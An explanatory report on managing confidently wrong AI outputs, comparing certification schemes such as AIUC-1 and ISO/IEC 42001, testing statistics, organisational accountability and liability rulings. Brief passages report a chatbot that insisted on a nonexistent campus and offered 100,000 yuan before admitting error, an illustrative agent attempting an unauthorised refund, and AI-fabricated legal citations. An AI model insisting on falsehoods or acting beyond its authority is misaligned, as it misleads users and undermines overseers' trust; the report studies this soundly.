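AIUC writes the standard, runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificates. It also accredits the outside auditors who assess the other controls. For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, separate accreditation bodies oversee the companies that issue certificates.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the most important concern. He cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too high. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

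The founders' reply is somewhat persuasive for large losses but less so for small, frequent errors, because a customer who believes a false answer about a $180 refund and never complains costs an insurer nothing. AIUC's financial incentive is therefore to prevent insurance claims, which can be rare even when errors are common.

AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board. It also warned that relying on a few assurance companies or testing methods could lead to "correlated false confidence". If one company tests most agents in the same way, a blind spot in its tests affects all of them.

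Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, describes itself as an independent assessor that doesn't act as a consultant. This removes the risk that it audits its own advice. But clients choose and pay their auditor, as they do for ISO certificates, so an auditor that is too strict may lose business.

Scope is another weakness. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller can decide which of its agents to certify. AIUC did propose a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but for the board's glossary rather than for AIUC-1. A buyer should ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

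### The schemes side by side

This table compares the schemes with NIST's Generative AI Profile, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act.

| Scheme | Term used | Systems covered | Legal force | Who must act | Is output tested? | Numerical threshold | Proof required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISACA | Hallucination, "confidently wrong" | High-impact AI | None | Organisations that use AI | Validation checks advised | None | None |
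| OWASP | Misinformation | Applications built on language models | None | Whoever builds the application | Automatic validation advised | None | None |
| FINOS | Hallucination and inaccurate outputs | Generative AI in finance | None | The financial firm | Yes, before launch | Set by the firm | Test records and sign-off, but no certificate |
| IMDA | Hallucination and inaccuracy | Text applications built on language models | None | Developers and testers of the application | Yes, mainly before launch | Set by the organisation | Test results, but no certificate |
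| HITRUST | Confabulation | Generative AI | Contract only | The organisation seeking certification | Partly, through red teaming | None for this threat | Outside assessment |
| AIUC-1 | Hallucinated output | AI agents | Contract only | The company seeking certification | Yes, by outsiders every three months | No maximum error rate | Audit and test reports |
| NIST profile | Confabulation | Generative AI | None | Any organisation that adopts it | Suggested | Set by the organisation | None |
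| ISO/IEC 42001 | No specific term | All AI | Contract only | The certified organisation | The organisation defines its tests | Set by the organisation | Outside audit |
| EU AI Act | No specific term; requires "accuracy" | High-risk AI | Law, from December 2027 at the earliest | Provider and deployer | Provider must declare accuracy | "Appropriate", with no number | Technical documents and instructions for use |

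"Contract only" means nobody has to get the certificate unless a customer requires it. A large customer's demand may affect a small software company more than a law that doesn't apply for another year.

The schemes use different names for the problem, and none sets an acceptable error rate. Only AIUC-1 requires regular outside tests for hallucinations, so a buyer should find it easiest to get a recent error rate from a company with that certificate. The buyer still has to ask for the test report, because the certificate doesn't require the agent to meet a specific rate.

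### An invented refund policy

Suppose the online shop rents a support agent from a software company. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks about returning a $180 helmet after 45 days, and the agent replies that loyalty programme members have 60 days. The shop has never had such a rule. Each scheme leads to a somewhat different investigation of this error.

| Scheme | Name for the failure | What should have prevented it | What an auditor or investigator would ask to see |
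| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISACA | Hallucination | A validation check, with a person able to override the reply | The log, the model version and the escalation route |
| OWASP | Misinformation | Retrieval of the real policy and automatic validation | No audit exists, but the validation records would help |
| FINOS | Hallucination | Tests against known refund rules | Test cases, acceptance criteria and the sign-off |
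| IMDA | Hallucination and inaccuracy | Tests on the shop's policies and on questions they don't cover | The threshold and the results |
| HITRUST | Confabulation | Threat modelling and red teaming | The threat model, red-team findings and model card |
| AIUC-1 | Hallucinated output | A check that the reply matches the policy | The latest quarterly test report and the record of fixes |
| NIST profile | Confabulation | A launch threshold and checks against known answers | No audit exists, but the threshold and test would help |
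| ISO/IEC 42001 | A nonconformity, if the shop broke its own rules | The tests and criteria that the shop defined | The criteria, the results and the corrective action |
| EU AI Act | No name, because the agent isn't high-risk | No accuracy rule applies | Whether customers knew they were dealing with an AI |

OWASP cites a similar real case, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave travellers false information and the airline lost a lawsuit over it.

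The example also shows a gap between controls on an agent's actions and controls on its words. AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a worked illustration of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The controls include a list of approved tools, a limit on transaction size, a record of each tool use and, optionally, human approval. These would stop the agent from paying the $180 but not from promising it, because a promise is text and requires no payment tool. The record of tool use might be empty, so the investigator would need the log of replies and the passages the agent had retrieved.

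A quarterly test could easily miss the problem too. Suppose the agent invents a rule in 5% of its replies about refunds, and the outside test includes ten refund questions. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten replies will contain an invented rule. With 100 refund questions, the chance falls below 1%. An auditor who sees "no hallucinations found" should ask how many questions the test included on each important subject.

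The software company holds the certificate, and the tests behind it may have used sample documents rather than this shop's returns policy. AIUC itself told the board that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has configured the system properly. The shop should run its own test before launch, and IMDA's kit would be a good guide.

### Certify the process or test the answers?

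Output testing measures what customers care about. Even a modest test would reveal that an organisation had set itself a lax limit, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not.

The case for certifying processes is that a test covers only the questions in it and doesn't fix anything. Suppose a shop's AI agent gets an excellent test score in January, but nobody is responsible for the agent afterwards. In March the shop changes its returns policy but leaves the old policy in the agent's document collection. The January score was accurate but no longer applies, and nobody is responsible for noticing. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could discover that no one was in charge of the agent.

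Zeltser advises buyers to check for both certificates, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it. The same evidence can also support both. IMDA aligned its kit with NIST's measurement actions and ISO/IEC 42001's AI life-cycle controls. A certified company could use the kit to produce the tests that the ISO standard leaves the company to define.

If a buyer can get only a process certificate or a recent test on its own documents, the test is usually better evidence. A certificate is more informative when the auditor checks both that controls exist and that they work. AIUC distinguishes between controls that are "suitably designed" and controls that operate effectively. A rule that a person must approve every refund is well designed on paper but achieves little if that person approves everything. FINOS warns about this in its advice on human approval of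 agents' actions, and treats an approval rate that stays near 100% as a reason to investigate. The rate could also be high because the agent is usually right, so planting a few known errors would test the reviewer more directly.

### How long does a test result last?

A test result applies to the system as it was tested, so any change that affects the system's answers can make the result out of date. AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a long list of such changes, including a new model version, new instructions, different retrieval sources and a different customer population. FINOS urged the board to consider risks from agents' architecture and gradual changes to it, as well as from the underlying model.

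AIUC-1's schedule leaves a gap in outside testing after a company changes an agent's model. If outside experts test the agent on 1 October and the company replaces the model on 8 October, customers use the new model for 85 days before the next outside test on 1 January. During that time, the independent result that buyers see describes the old model. The company must still formally approve the new model under E004 and test it internally under C002.

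Changes that the company doesn't know about are worse, because nobody approves or tests them. FINOS warns that developers may alter a model, its hidden instructions or the hardware it runs on without telling customers. Besides version pinning, FINOS recommends a contract that requires the developer to give notice of updates.

AIUC-1's E004 gives an example threshold under which a change needs approval if it moves test performance by 10% in either direction. How strict this is depends on what the test measures. If an agent's accuracy falls from 98% to 89%, the drop is less than 10% in both percentage points and relative terms, although wrong answers have risen from 2% to 11%. If the company tracks the error rate instead, an increase from 20 to 22 errors in 1,000 answers counts as a 10% change, but chance alone could easily cause it. A company would do better to base the threshold on the number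 of extra errors it isn't willing to accept.

The shop can also repeat a fixed set of questions every night, which takes little work if software marks the replies. With 200 questions, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 11% would increase the expected number of wrong answers from 4 to 22. The shop would likely notice that without waiting three months. But it must keep the answer key up to date. If it shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and forgets to change the key, the test will mark the outdated answer as correct.

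Bank supervisors face the same difficulty. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* argues that generative AI undermines the assumptions behind periodic review, which suited older statistical models that behaved the same way each time, and proposes continuous supervision instead. For an agent that gives thousands of answers a day, nightly tests and a retest after every known change seem more useful than reviews on fixed dates, though an outside test every few months is still worthwhile as a check on the company's own testing.

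### Is there evidence that any scheme reduces errors?

No published study appears to show that any of these certificates, or any of this guidance as a whole, lowers the rate of wrong answers. Evidence supports some of the measures they recommend, such as retrieval and link checking, but a company can earn a certificate with weak versions of them.

The pilot in *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* is the closest thing to a test, and it found a large fall in hallucinations. The controls drew on NIST's framework and on internal-control principles that accountants use. But the researchers designed their own controls and applied them to an old model, so the result doesn't show what would happen at a company that adopted NIST's profile or bought a certificate.

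Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that AIUC-1 puts systems through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. These are attempts to make the agent misbehave, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but don't measure how often it gives an ordinary customer the wrong return period. We could infer from 5,000 correct answers that an agent's true error rate is almost certainly below 0.06% only if the questions were a random sample of what customers ask.

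Researchers could feasibly test whether preparing for certification reduces an agent's errors by asking it the same questions before and after its company prepares. They would need about 900 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. They would also have to keep the underlying model fixed, or they might attribute a newer model's improvement to certification.

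AIUC is in the best position to begin because its standard already requires test results every three months. If it published the failure rates of all certified agents at their first and later tests, including those that got worse, outsiders could at least see whether errors fall after certification. For a single agent, a buyer can already ask for two consecutive quarterly reports, each giving the number of questions and wrong answers and the model version.

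## Who inside an organisation is responsible?

A test report achieves little unless somebody has to act on it. Suppose the online shop finds that 2.6% of its assistant's answers are still wrong with the detector and reviewers in place. Engineers and reviewers can try to lower that figure, but somebody has to decide whether the assistant keeps answering customers in the meantime.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends that every generative AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. Five US associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsor COSO, and many companies base their financial controls on its general framework.

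The owner should normally be a business manager rather than an engineer, because accepting an error rate is mostly a decision about money and customers. In the shop's case, 260 wrong answers in 10,000 cost $52,000 at $200 each, and 1,350 reviews cost $5,400 at $4 each. Suppose doubling the time for each review doubles its cost and raises the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 75%. The shop would spend another $5,400 to avoid 60 errors that would have cost $12,000. A manager who pays for both will probably agree. But if customer service pays for the reviews and another department pays for the errors, the customer service manager sees only the extra $5,400.

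### The three lines model

Large organisations often use the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors called the "three lines of defence" until 2020, to divide responsibility for risk. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), applies the model to AI in financial firms and still uses the older name.

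The first line is the people who run the business and its systems. At the shop, the business owner decides what the assistant is for and accepts the remaining errors, the technical team builds and tests it, and the reviewers correct the answers in their queue. Reviewers are part of the first line, not an independent check, because they help produce the answers and their manager may be under pressure to reply to customers quickly.

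Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They track AI risks across the organisation and challenge the first line's assessments. They are the right people to choose the known errors used to test the reviewers, because the reviewers' own manager might choose easy ones. They can also check that the 2.6% is a share of all answers, not of a different total that makes the figure look better.

Internal audit, the third line, examines whether everyone else is doing their job, and usually reports to the board rather than to the managers it audits. An auditor might pick five past launches and check whether the owner set the error threshold before seeing the test results, but wouldn't recheck warranty answers one by one.

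The board oversees all of this. The FSB wants the board and senior management to decide how much risk the organisation will take, which can include banning some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas. A board can't choose a threshold for every chatbot, but it can ask for regular reports on failures and on any threshold a manager has raised.

Extra layers of review don't help much if they all rely on the same evidence. If risk staff read only the technical team's test report, and auditors read only the risk staff's approval, all three departments are relying on one test. At least one person outside the technical team should ask the assistant questions and check its answers independently.

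A shop with a dozen employees can't staff three lines of defence, and the FSB accepts that smaller firms will do less. A sensible minimum is for someone who didn't set up the assistant to test it before launch.

### Who decides what?

Disputes tend to start over particular decisions, so a list of decisions is more useful than a list of roles. This division of responsibility for the shop combines advice from the FSB and COSO with some judgement about what would work in practice.

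| Decision | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a use | Business owner, or senior management if the risk is high | Technical team, which restricts the system to that use | Risk and compliance, before launch |
| Set the error threshold | Business owner, within the board's limits | Technical team, which builds the tests and alerts | Risk and compliance, then internal audit |
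| Release a model update | Business owner, after seeing new test results | Technical team, which keeps the old version ready | A tester who didn't work on the update |
| Stop the system | Business owner, lead reviewer or engineer on duty, each acting alone | Engineer on duty | Risk and compliance, which also run drills |
| Tell those affected | Business owner and head of compliance, with senior management if they disagree | Customer service | Internal audit, from the logs |

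The FSB recommends setting performance thresholds before anyone sees the outputs, where possible. It also recommends that the thresholds separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that signal a serious problem. The shop might accept up to 2% wrong answers, investigate between 2% and 4%, and switch to human replies above 4%. At 2.6%, the owner would have to order an investigation. The owner could propose a higher limit instead, but should have to give the risk staff a written reason.

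One person should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require two people. Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers 500 warranty questions a day, and an expired document makes 20% of the answers wrong. The 100 daily errors cost $20,000, while sending all 500 questions to staff would cost $2,000 at $4 each. If a reviewer notices the problem on Friday evening but can't get permission to stop the assistant until Monday, the two-day delay costs the shop about $36,000 more than using staff would have.

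The owner's conflict of interest is clearest in deciding what to tell customers, because the owner approved the system and has a reason to play the error down. In 2025, for example, Deloitte's first assurance to its client was quick and turned out to be wrong. A head of compliance who can insist on a proper search before anyone gives assurances would reduce that risk. The shop also needs logs that identify every customer who received the wrong answer. COSO recommends deciding in advance who must be told about an incident and how quickly.

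### What banks learned from older models

Banks have the most developed system for checking models because they have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate future losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of such models, known by its Federal Reserve reference number, SR 11-7. Its best-known requirement was independent validation. The people who validated a model generally had to have no part in building or using it, and no stake in whether it passed.

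A validator examines the model's design and assumptions, tests it, and compares its outputs with what happened later. Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 450 do. The validator can report that the model underestimated defaults by a third, and the bank can adjust the model or stop using it.

Validators also need influence. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get things changed. An expert, independent junior analyst who finds that a chatbot gives wrong answers 5% of the time, but can't delay its launch, may still not provide effective challenge. The same test works well for anyone who reviews AI output.

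US regulators have since replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued jointly on 17 April. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and still calls for banks to validate most models before first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, a bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. Internal audit should judge whether the validation is rigorous, not repeat it.

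The revision is looser in other ways. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as principles-based and more flexible. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Under the new text, the quality of validation also depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on where the validators sit in the organisation. That is reasonable in principle, since a separate department can do careless work, but an outsider can check an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a review.

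The larger change for confidently wrong outputs is in a footnote, which excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a model that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that tells applicants why they were rejected. NIST's profile covers the chatbot but not the scoring model. The agencies expect a bank's general risk management to guide its choice of controls for anything excluded. KPMG reported that the agencies planned to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

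Despite the exclusion, a bank loses little by applying testing before launch and effective challenge to its chatbot, because neither depends on later outcomes such as loan defaults. There is a decent argument for the exclusion, since a bank can't check a chatbot's answers against later outcomes the way it checks a loan model against defaults. A false statement about an overdraft fee leaves no such record unless the customer complains. But a bank can still have someone look up the correct fee for a sample of answers.

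### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The FSB covers generative AI and agents. It published its draft on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version followed on 15 October, with additions on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

Four of the 12 practices in the FSB's draft concern governance of the whole organisation, and the other eight concern individual systems. The draft recommends that staff who took no part in designing or developing a system monitor it after launch. Firms should also record who is responsible at each stage, because the people change as a system moves from design to daily use. Like FINOS, the FSB wants firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything.

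In one example from the draft, developmental testing led a large international bank to postpone a machine-learning model for its trading business and keep its existing non-AI model. The bank had expected the new model to perform better, but tests showed that it didn't do so consistently and that its training data didn't represent the data it would receive in use. The example is useful because such decisions rarely become public, though the FSB doesn't identify the bank or who made the decision.

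The practices are voluntary and set no error rates. When the FSB (2026) opened the consultation, it stressed that they were not an international standard. It also stressed that it had not developed them to address recent risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models, though some of the practices would help.

### Who can change the settings?

COSO's February 2026 guidance is the most specific about separating duties. It starts from the premise that generative AI outputs "can be confidently wrong" and advises organisations to treat them as claims that need validation. It then applies COSO's general internal control framework to eight kinds of task, from extracting data to summarising documents.

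In one example, an AI agent matches records in a company's accounts. It posts a match automatically if its confidence is above a set threshold, and sends everything else to a person. If the manager of an overloaded review team could lower this threshold from 98% to 90%, the queue would shrink overnight and the team's figures would improve, but more wrong entries would reach the accounts unreviewed. COSO therefore recommends that more than one person approve any change to the threshold, and that the company check a sample of entries afterwards. More generally, people who configure an AI system shouldn't also approve its outputs.

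According to COSO, if a manager approves the agent's matches by looking only at its output, the company is relying on the AI and needs stronger evidence that it works. If someone instead redoes all or a sample of the matches and records the result, the company isn't relying on the AI and doesn't need that stronger evidence. COSO applies this distinction only to controls over financial reporting, but it would suit a consultant's report equally well. A partner who reads a summary of a court case and finds it convincing is still relying on the AI unless they also read the court's orders.

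The weakest part of the guidance is its advice on hallucinations. COSO suggests requiring extra review or citations, or blocking an action, when confidence in an output falls below an acceptable level. This lets confident errors through, despite the guidance's own premise. COSO also recommends checks that don't have this problem, including comparing several models and having people review a sample of transactions. COSO's sponsors include the professional bodies of the accountants and internal auditors who would do much of this work, so the sponsors have an interest in recommending more of it.

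### When another company built the model

Most organisations rent their models, so at least three companies may be involved in the shop's AI assistant: a developer that trains the model, a software company that builds an agent on it, and the shop itself. ISO's draft list of stakeholders divides the risks among such parties in general terms, but their contracts determine what they owe one another.

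Under standard terms, AI suppliers commonly provide outputs "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and leave the customer to check them. They also tend to cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. If the shop pays $24,000 a year and wrong answers cost it $52,000, it would recover less than half of its loss even if its claim succeeded in full. Whatever the contract terms, the shop still has to deal with its own customers, who may have legal claims against it. The large banks in one of the FSB's case studies likewise recognise that they remain accountable for results from AI they didn't build.

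A deployer with some bargaining power can negotiate contract terms. The FSB recommends contracts that give the customer rights to information and audits, and mentions warranties and indemnities as a way to compensate for a supplier's secrecy. Some large banks ask for standardised disclosures about each AI product. If the answers are incomplete, they ask for an outside attestation or do more tests themselves.

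The most useful evidence is a recent test of the exact version on offer, with the number of questions, wrong answers and abstentions for each subject. A model with a 3% error rate over 2,000 questions can still have a 15% error rate on the 100 questions about warranties, because those account for only 15 of the 60 errors. A general description of the model is less helpful because, as the FSB points out, such documents may not explain how to integrate a model safely into a particular firm.

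A small shop usually has to accept the supplier's terms or go elsewhere, but it can still write 200 questions from its own policies and test the product on them before signing. Similarly, under US banking guidance, banks should validate covered models that they buy, even when the supplier keeps the code secret. If a supplier offers neither evidence nor notice of changes, the shop should use the product only for low-risk questions, or not at all.

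When the developer changes the model, it should announce the change and say how long the old version will remain available. The software company should then retest its agent. The shop knows its own policies better than either supplier, so it should test the agent on them next, and its business owner should decide whether to accept the update. All this has to fit into the notice period. If the developer gives 30 days' notice and the software company spends 25 of them testing before it tells the shop, the shop has five days left. The shop's contract should therefore require the software company to pass on the notice immediately.

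COSO describes a legal team that used generative AI to find termination clauses in contracts. An update to a supplier's text-recognition software made the results worse. A quarterly check found the problem, and the team returned to the old version within 24 hours, but the worse version could have been running for up to three months by then. A nightly test would have shortened that period much more than a faster rollback.

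### Could anyone switch it off?

The decision table is of little use if nobody can carry out its decisions. ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. A further 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% expected it to take longer. In the full results, 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems (ISACA, 2026).

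The 56% reflects what respondents knew, not the share of organisations that can't stop their AI. A privacy specialist may not know what the engineer on duty knows. The question also concerned security incidents. Halting a system that gives wrong answers might take longer, because an intrusion can set off an alarm and a false statement about a warranty usually doesn't. The respondents work in fields such as audit and security, so they don't represent employees in general, but their uncertainty is more worrying because an organisation would expect them to know.

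The poll also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. The most common answer was the board or executives, at 28%, followed by the chief information or technology officer at 18% and the chief information security officer at 13%. Another 20% didn't know. The board may well be ultimately responsible, but it can't switch off an assistant at short notice. Only 38% of respondents were confident that their board understood AI risks and was acting against them.

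An organisation can run a drill to find out how quickly it can switch off an AI system. The shop could switch off warranty answers at a quiet hour, time how long it takes, and check that customers' questions reach a person. It should run the drill without its most experienced engineer, who might be on holiday when a real problem occurs.

### One owner or several?

The main argument for a single accountable owner is that when several people are responsible, each can assume another has checked. In its statement about its withdrawn report, for instance, KPMG didn't identify anyone whose job was to verify the sources. With a named owner, a reviewer who finds a problem knows whom to call, and senior managers find it harder to blame whichever reviewer approved the wrong answer.

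However, naming an owner doesn't catch errors. Deloitte had a partner in charge of its 2025 report, and the invented book still reached the client. A single owner may lack the expertise to notice a problem, or have a reason to ignore it. A manager whose bonus depends on how many questions the assistant handles will be tempted to accept a high error rate. COSO's advice to judge people on accuracy as well as adoption would reduce this temptation, but somebody who doesn't report to the owner still has to check the figures.

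Shared responsibility brings in more expertise and makes it harder for one person to hide a bad result, but it can lead to inaction. A committee of legal, risk, technical and business staff may agree that an error rate of 2.6% is too high, then spend a month discussing whose budget should pay for more reviews while the assistant keeps answering questions.

Nobody seems to have measured which arrangement lets fewer errors through, so the choice rests on reasoning and a handful of public failures. The most sensible compromise is to give each decision one owner and let risk and compliance staff delay a launch or take a disagreement to senior management. The owner can then act quickly but can't approve the evidence alone.

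Even this leaves a gap between departments. If the legal team changes the returns policy without knowing that the assistant uses it, the assistant's owner may never hear that the document is out of date. COSO recommends assigning responsibility for prompts and retrieval data as well as for whole systems. The shop could make one member of the legal team responsible for every policy document the assistant uses, and require that person to replace the old version before a new policy takes effect.

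## Who is legally and financially liable for the harm?

If a shop's AI assistant misleads a customer because nobody replaced an old returns policy, the customer could try to recover the loss from the shop, the software company or the developer. The chance of success depends largely on the customer's relationship with each of them. A company owes its customers more care than a developer owes a stranger, and a lawyer has duties to the court whatever software the lawyer uses.

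### A customer who relied on a chatbot

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused because it didn't accept retroactive applications.

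The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

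Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement price, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts.

An employee may well have written the chatbot's wrong answer in Moffatt v. Air Canada, though many people, including OWASP, cite the case as an example of AI misinformation. Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal treated the chatbot's reply like any other text on the airline's website. If an employee did write the answer, the ruling is more useful to customers, because they don't have to prove that a language model was involved.

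The timing of the question can matter more. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent about returns before buying the $180 helmet, and buys it because the agent says returns are accepted for 60 days. If the shop refuses the return on day 45, the customer has relied on that answer and lost money. But if the customer first asks on day 45, as in the earlier example, the 30-day period has already run out and the false answer didn't cause the purchase. In a claim like Moffatt's, the customer might then recover only the cost of posting the helmet back. Consumer law in some countries may be more generous.

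### A chatbot offers 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court reached a different result in a case where the chatbot promised compensation. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the error only after Liang showed it the official admissions information. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

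The court first found that the chatbot had not made a binding promise. An AI has no legal personality, so it can't make a promise of its own, and the court found that the chatbot hadn't acted as the company's agent or messenger.

The remaining issue was the false information about the campus. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused harm. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* says the duty of care the court applied involves taking measures to improve accuracy and warning users about the system's limits. The developer had done enough of both, and Liang couldn't show a loss. According to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, the judges also warned that strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault,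 could hinder innovation.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Air Canada knew its own fares and its customer overpaid, whereas the Chinese developer's general chatbot made a mistake about a university the developer had no connection to, and the user lost nothing measurable. The Hangzhou ruling's reasoning about promises would be harder to defend for the shop's agent, because a shop that lets an agent handle returns invites customers to treat the agent's replies as the shop's own.

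### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since dealt with the same failure many times. They rarely need to ask how the software works, because lawyers have always had to check what they cite.

On 29 October 2026, two High Court judges in London criticised a senior prosecutor in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin). A boy was challenging the Crown Prosecution Service's decision to continue prosecuting him for something he allegedly did at age 11. The prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days after she made it, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute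 Child* (2026), so at least one senior colleague had a chance to notice the error. The boy's lawyers found it after they received the record in October.

The prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009, *R v JTB*. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called her explanation of the error "unsatisfactory" but held that the error didn't affect the outcome. The boy's barrister had accepted that the real question was whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, and the judges decided they weren't. They dismissed the boy's challenge and didn't indicate they would take any action over the citation.

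The court didn't establish where *R v J* came from. The Guardian reported that it understood the source to be an AI answer from an internet search. According to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Guardian's story, the service responded that it has strict rules, including that a person must check AI output. The service carried out an internal review and reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources.

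The CPS had already put two invented authorities before the High Court in an extradition case. A junior barrister copied them from the original document into a later one, and nobody noticed they were invented when the court first considered the appeal, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. The CPS then reviewed 78 of the responsible lawyer's cases, which seems proportionate.

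In *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska lawyer filed a brief in a criminal appeal that contained two fictitious citations. She admitted that she hadn't checked them sufficiently and couldn't explain how they got there, but said "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The court didn't decide whether AI had produced the citations, and didn't need to, because lawyers must verify their citations either way.

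The Nebraska Supreme Court had laid the groundwork in March in a divorce case, *Prososki v. Regan*. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan* explains that, under the ruling, deliberately avoiding the truth or failing to verify an authority can count as "knowingly" misleading a court. A lawyer therefore can't use the chatbot's apparent certainty as a defense.

The court in *Prososki* also struck out the whole brief and dismissed the appeal, so the client lost the chance to have it heard because the lawyer failed to check. A client in that position might sue the lawyer for malpractice, but would usually have to show that a proper appeal would have succeeded.

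Penalties for lawyers who submit AI fabrications vary widely. In November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases, though she had also neglected clients' cases and committed other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. Being caught doesn't always make lawyers more careful. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

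### How many court cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely used count of court cases involving material invented by AI. His database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on such material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out mere accusations by the opposing party and doesn't try to count every fake citation.

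*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most cases involve people who represent themselves. Of 50 entries dated between 4 and 17 November 2025, 29 involve such people and 19 involve lawyers. The other two involve an expert witness in Germany, whose fee the court reduced to zero, and a judge in Colombia, whose order the Supreme Court quashed. Only four of the 50 entries record a sum of money. The largest was $28,000, of which $25,000 was for costs. Warnings are much more common, and many entries list no sanction.

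The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November and would reach about 200 by the end of December at the same pace, although decisions may take time to reach the database. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also thinks 2,334 cases isn't many, "all things considered".

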